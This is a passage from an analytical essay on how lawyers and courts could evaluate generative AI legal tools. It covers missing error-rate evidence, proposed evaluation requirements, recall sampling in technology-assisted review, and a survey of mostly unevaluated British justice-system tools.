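Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, argues that the rules demand something lawyers can't do. A lawyer can check output in proportion to the risk only if they know how often the tool fails at the task, how serious its failures are and how likely a reviewer is to catch them. Williams finds no body of evidence that covers all three for generative AI in law. Researchers have measured how often some tools fail, but each study covers particular tools at one point in time, and the methods differ too much to compare the results.

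The New York State Bar Association's AI committee acknowledged that independent benchmarks are not available, but still advised lawyers to vet tools for reliability and accuracy. Instructors in the association's courses tell lawyers to ask whether a tool has a known error rate. The New York City Bar Association keeps its advice general because the tools change quickly.

Williams argues that procedure has taken the place of the missing evidence. Firms write policies, which are easy to audit, and courts order training. The policies and training both rely on human review, but a reviewer who spots an invented case may still not notice that a relevant case is missing. The ABA suggests consulting specialists, but they have no settled evidence to draw on either. Some lawyers test a tool on a few documents and then trust it, without recording or sharing the results.

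Measuring how well the tools work then falls to the people least able to do it. One guide for legal aid organisations tells them to define their own success metrics, including error rates. In 2024, after an expert witness used Copilot to check his calculations, a New York judge entered the same calculation into Copilot on three court computers and got three different answers. That was a sensible test, but the next judge has to test the tool again.

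Williams's argument is stronger for some errors than for others. A lawyer can find invented cases without knowing the error rate by looking up every citation, as the rules require. Lawyers need error rates when they want to check only part of the output, as Opinion 512 allows after testing, or when the error is an omission that checking the text won't reveal. There is also a little more evidence than Williams suggests. Drozdov and colleagues counted how often research agents left out essential points, and the trial with Los Angeles debt cases measured how often reviewers accepted the software's wrong recommendations. But these results cover only a few tasks and go out of date when the model changes.

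### What a proper evaluation would need

Williams uses New York's documents as a requirements analyst would use interview notes, and derives from them nine functional requirements for a shared system that evaluates legal AI.

| The system must | Example |
|---|---|
| Report how often a tool fails at each task | The share of case summaries that misstate the court's decision |
| Report how it performs in an office | Hours saved, or the share of drafts that reviewers accept unchanged |
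| Compare it with current practice | AI interviews of new clients against interviews by staff |
| Measure the errors typical of AI | How often a tool accepts a false premise or is confidently wrong |
| Let users set a limit for each task | A stricter limit for a filed brief than for an exploratory memo |
| Provide shared public tests | Standard questions with reference answers |
| Provide a test kit for private data | A legal aid office tests a tool on its own files |
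| Provide a way to establish the right answers | Patent lawyers agree on a key for patent questions |
| Attach conditions to every result | The task, length of the documents, jurisdiction and software version |

The system must also meet six quality requirements. It must report results for each task instead of one overall score, repeat its tests when the tools or the law change, record where its data came from, protect clients' secrets, handle scanned and irregular documents, and cover several languages and jurisdictions.

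Most of these come from the documents, but Williams adds some from general measurement practice, such as the need for a way to establish right answers. Several measures need careful reading. For example, if reviewers accept 95% of drafts unchanged, the tool may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading the drafts.

The study of default judgments in Los Angeles meets many of these requirements. For example, it used real scanned files, reported results for each task and compared the tool with work done without it. But the study took a university research team and tested only one version of one tool. Williams does not settle who would maintain such answer keys as the law changes, or who would decide when lawyers disagree about the right answer, and these questions may be harder than building the software.

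### Why courts accept error rates in document review

Williams finds that the evidence exists in one area of legal technology, technology-assisted review (TAR), which sorts documents by relevance. American courts have accepted TAR for more than a decade, starting with *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* in 2012.

Suppose a company has to hand over the relevant emails from a collection of 100,000. The software flags 10,000, and lawyers who read them find that 7,200 are relevant. To estimate what the software missed, the lawyers draw 1,500 emails at random from the 90,000 it rejected and find 30 relevant ones, or 2%. If that rate holds for all 90,000, the software missed about 1,800 relevant emails and found 7,200 out of about 9,000, so its recall (the share of relevant emails it found) is about 80%. Because this estimate relies on a sample, the true figure could plausibly be between about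 74% and 85%. The other side can argue that this is too low, and the judge can order the company to search further and sample again.

This works because the collection is fixed and a lawyer can judge each email quickly. It also works because the law requires only a reasonable search, so a company may have done its duty even if it missed some relevant emails.

Sampling is much less useful for checking a draft. Suppose the homeowner's lawyer has an AI tool write the argument that the surveyor's letter was too vague to start the three-year period. She could draw 1,500 English judgments at random and look for ones that the draft should have cited, but so few judgments bear on the point that the sample would probably contain none. Deciding whether a judgment belongs in the argument is also the research that the tool was supposed to do. An accuracy rate wouldn't satisfy the judge either, because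 every case cited in a brief has to be real.

Williams concludes that statistical methods don't apply to a generated document, which is true of a single draft but not of the tool that wrote it. A tester can give the tool 400 questions with known answers and count its failures, as Drozdov and colleagues did. The failure rate could help a lawyer decide whether to use the tool and how much time to set aside for checking, but it can't show whether a particular draft is correct.

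Some work lies between the two. Lawyers can sample deposition transcripts, debt files and police video, so they could get figures for these tasks like those for TAR, at a much lower cost than for open-ended research. Williams also points out that computing researchers developed the methods behind TAR and lawyers supplied the knowledge of the task, a combination neither group could have managed alone.

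### Forty-five British tools

The gap between use and evidence is just as wide in Britain. For the Nuffield Foundation's review, published in July 2026, Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in or close to the justice system. Twenty-seven were in live use, 12 were pilots and six were still exploratory. Only seven had a public evaluation, and one more evaluation was in progress. Of the 27 live tools, 22 had no public evaluation.

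The evaluators were not always independent. The government had assessed its own tools in three of the seven cases, and a seller had commissioned a fourth evaluation. The other three were academic. Some of the remaining tools may have had unpublished internal tests, but outsiders can't assess those.

Developers said that 17 of the tools have a person review the output and 10 do not, and they did not make this clear for 18. Nobody has published a study of whether the reviewers for the 17 tools catch mistakes.

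The evaluation of Caddy, an assistant for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice, had been only partly published when Sargeant wrote. Its developers ran a randomised trial in which each question went either to Caddy or to a human supervisor. They published selected results in a blog post, without the trial's size or method of analysis, and promised a fuller discussion. Meanwhile, Caddy went into six local offices, with a national expansion planned for 2026.

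A published evaluation can show that a tool works less well for some groups, which a single overall score would hide. Justice Connect, an Australian organisation that arranges free legal help, uses software to send each request to the right team. Mistica and colleagues (2021), whose work Sargeant describes, scored the software with a measure that combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. It scored 0.67 overall but 0.54 on requests from older people. The gap remained even in the areas of law where the software was strongest, such as family law, where it scored 0.79 overall and 0.55 for older people. Sargeant found no British study that breaks a tool's performance down by group.

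### Have lawyers always signed other people's work?

Many lawyers would answer Williams that the profession dealt with this problem long ago. Partners sign briefs that their juniors wrote, even though nobody has published the error rates of first-year associates. The signer has good reason to check the brief, knows the case and can decide how much checking it needs. The duty to check also still applies after a company updates its model. New York's Part 161 relies on much the same reasoning.

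This view is largely right for invented cases. Checking that a case exists takes little effort, the duty to check is clear, and the falling numbers in Charlotin's database are at least consistent with lawyers having learned to do so.

*Withers* exposes a weakness in this argument, though. The two local lawyers signed other people's work, as the argument describes, but neither read it properly. One had let the city's lead lawyer add his signature to earlier filings that he hadn't read. This habit presumably did little harm while people wrote the filings, because lawyers rarely invent cases. Part of the old system's success may therefore have come from careful authors rather than careful signers.

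A partner also knows more about a junior than a lawyer knows about a tool. The partner has seen the junior's past mistakes and so has a rough idea of how often they are wrong. The partner can ask how the junior found a case, and can expect them to worry about their own career. A lawyer can gain similar experience with a tool, but the company may replace the model behind it without changing the product's name.

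The threat of punishment works less reliably than the argument assumes. Withers's lead lawyer filed invented authorities again while awaiting Aycock's decision. Punishment also depends on someone noticing the error, and an omitted case may go unnoticed unless the other side finds it.

The comparison with people also counts against Williams in one respect, because human review was a weak safeguard in the Los Angeles court even without AI. Staff there approved some default judgments they should have rejected. If a tool must have a published error rate before a court relies on it, the court's existing practice should have one too, and the tool may look better by comparison. Williams allows for this by requiring each tool to be compared with current practice.

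The argument from tradition does not apply to people without lawyers, who have never signed a junior's work. Yet where a judge has adopted New York's model rule, they make the same certification as a partner in a large firm. A chatbot may be their only help, since low-income Americans get too little or no help with 92% of their civil legal problems, according to figures Williams cites. Williams found no research on whether such people can judge the quality of legal text AI writes for them.
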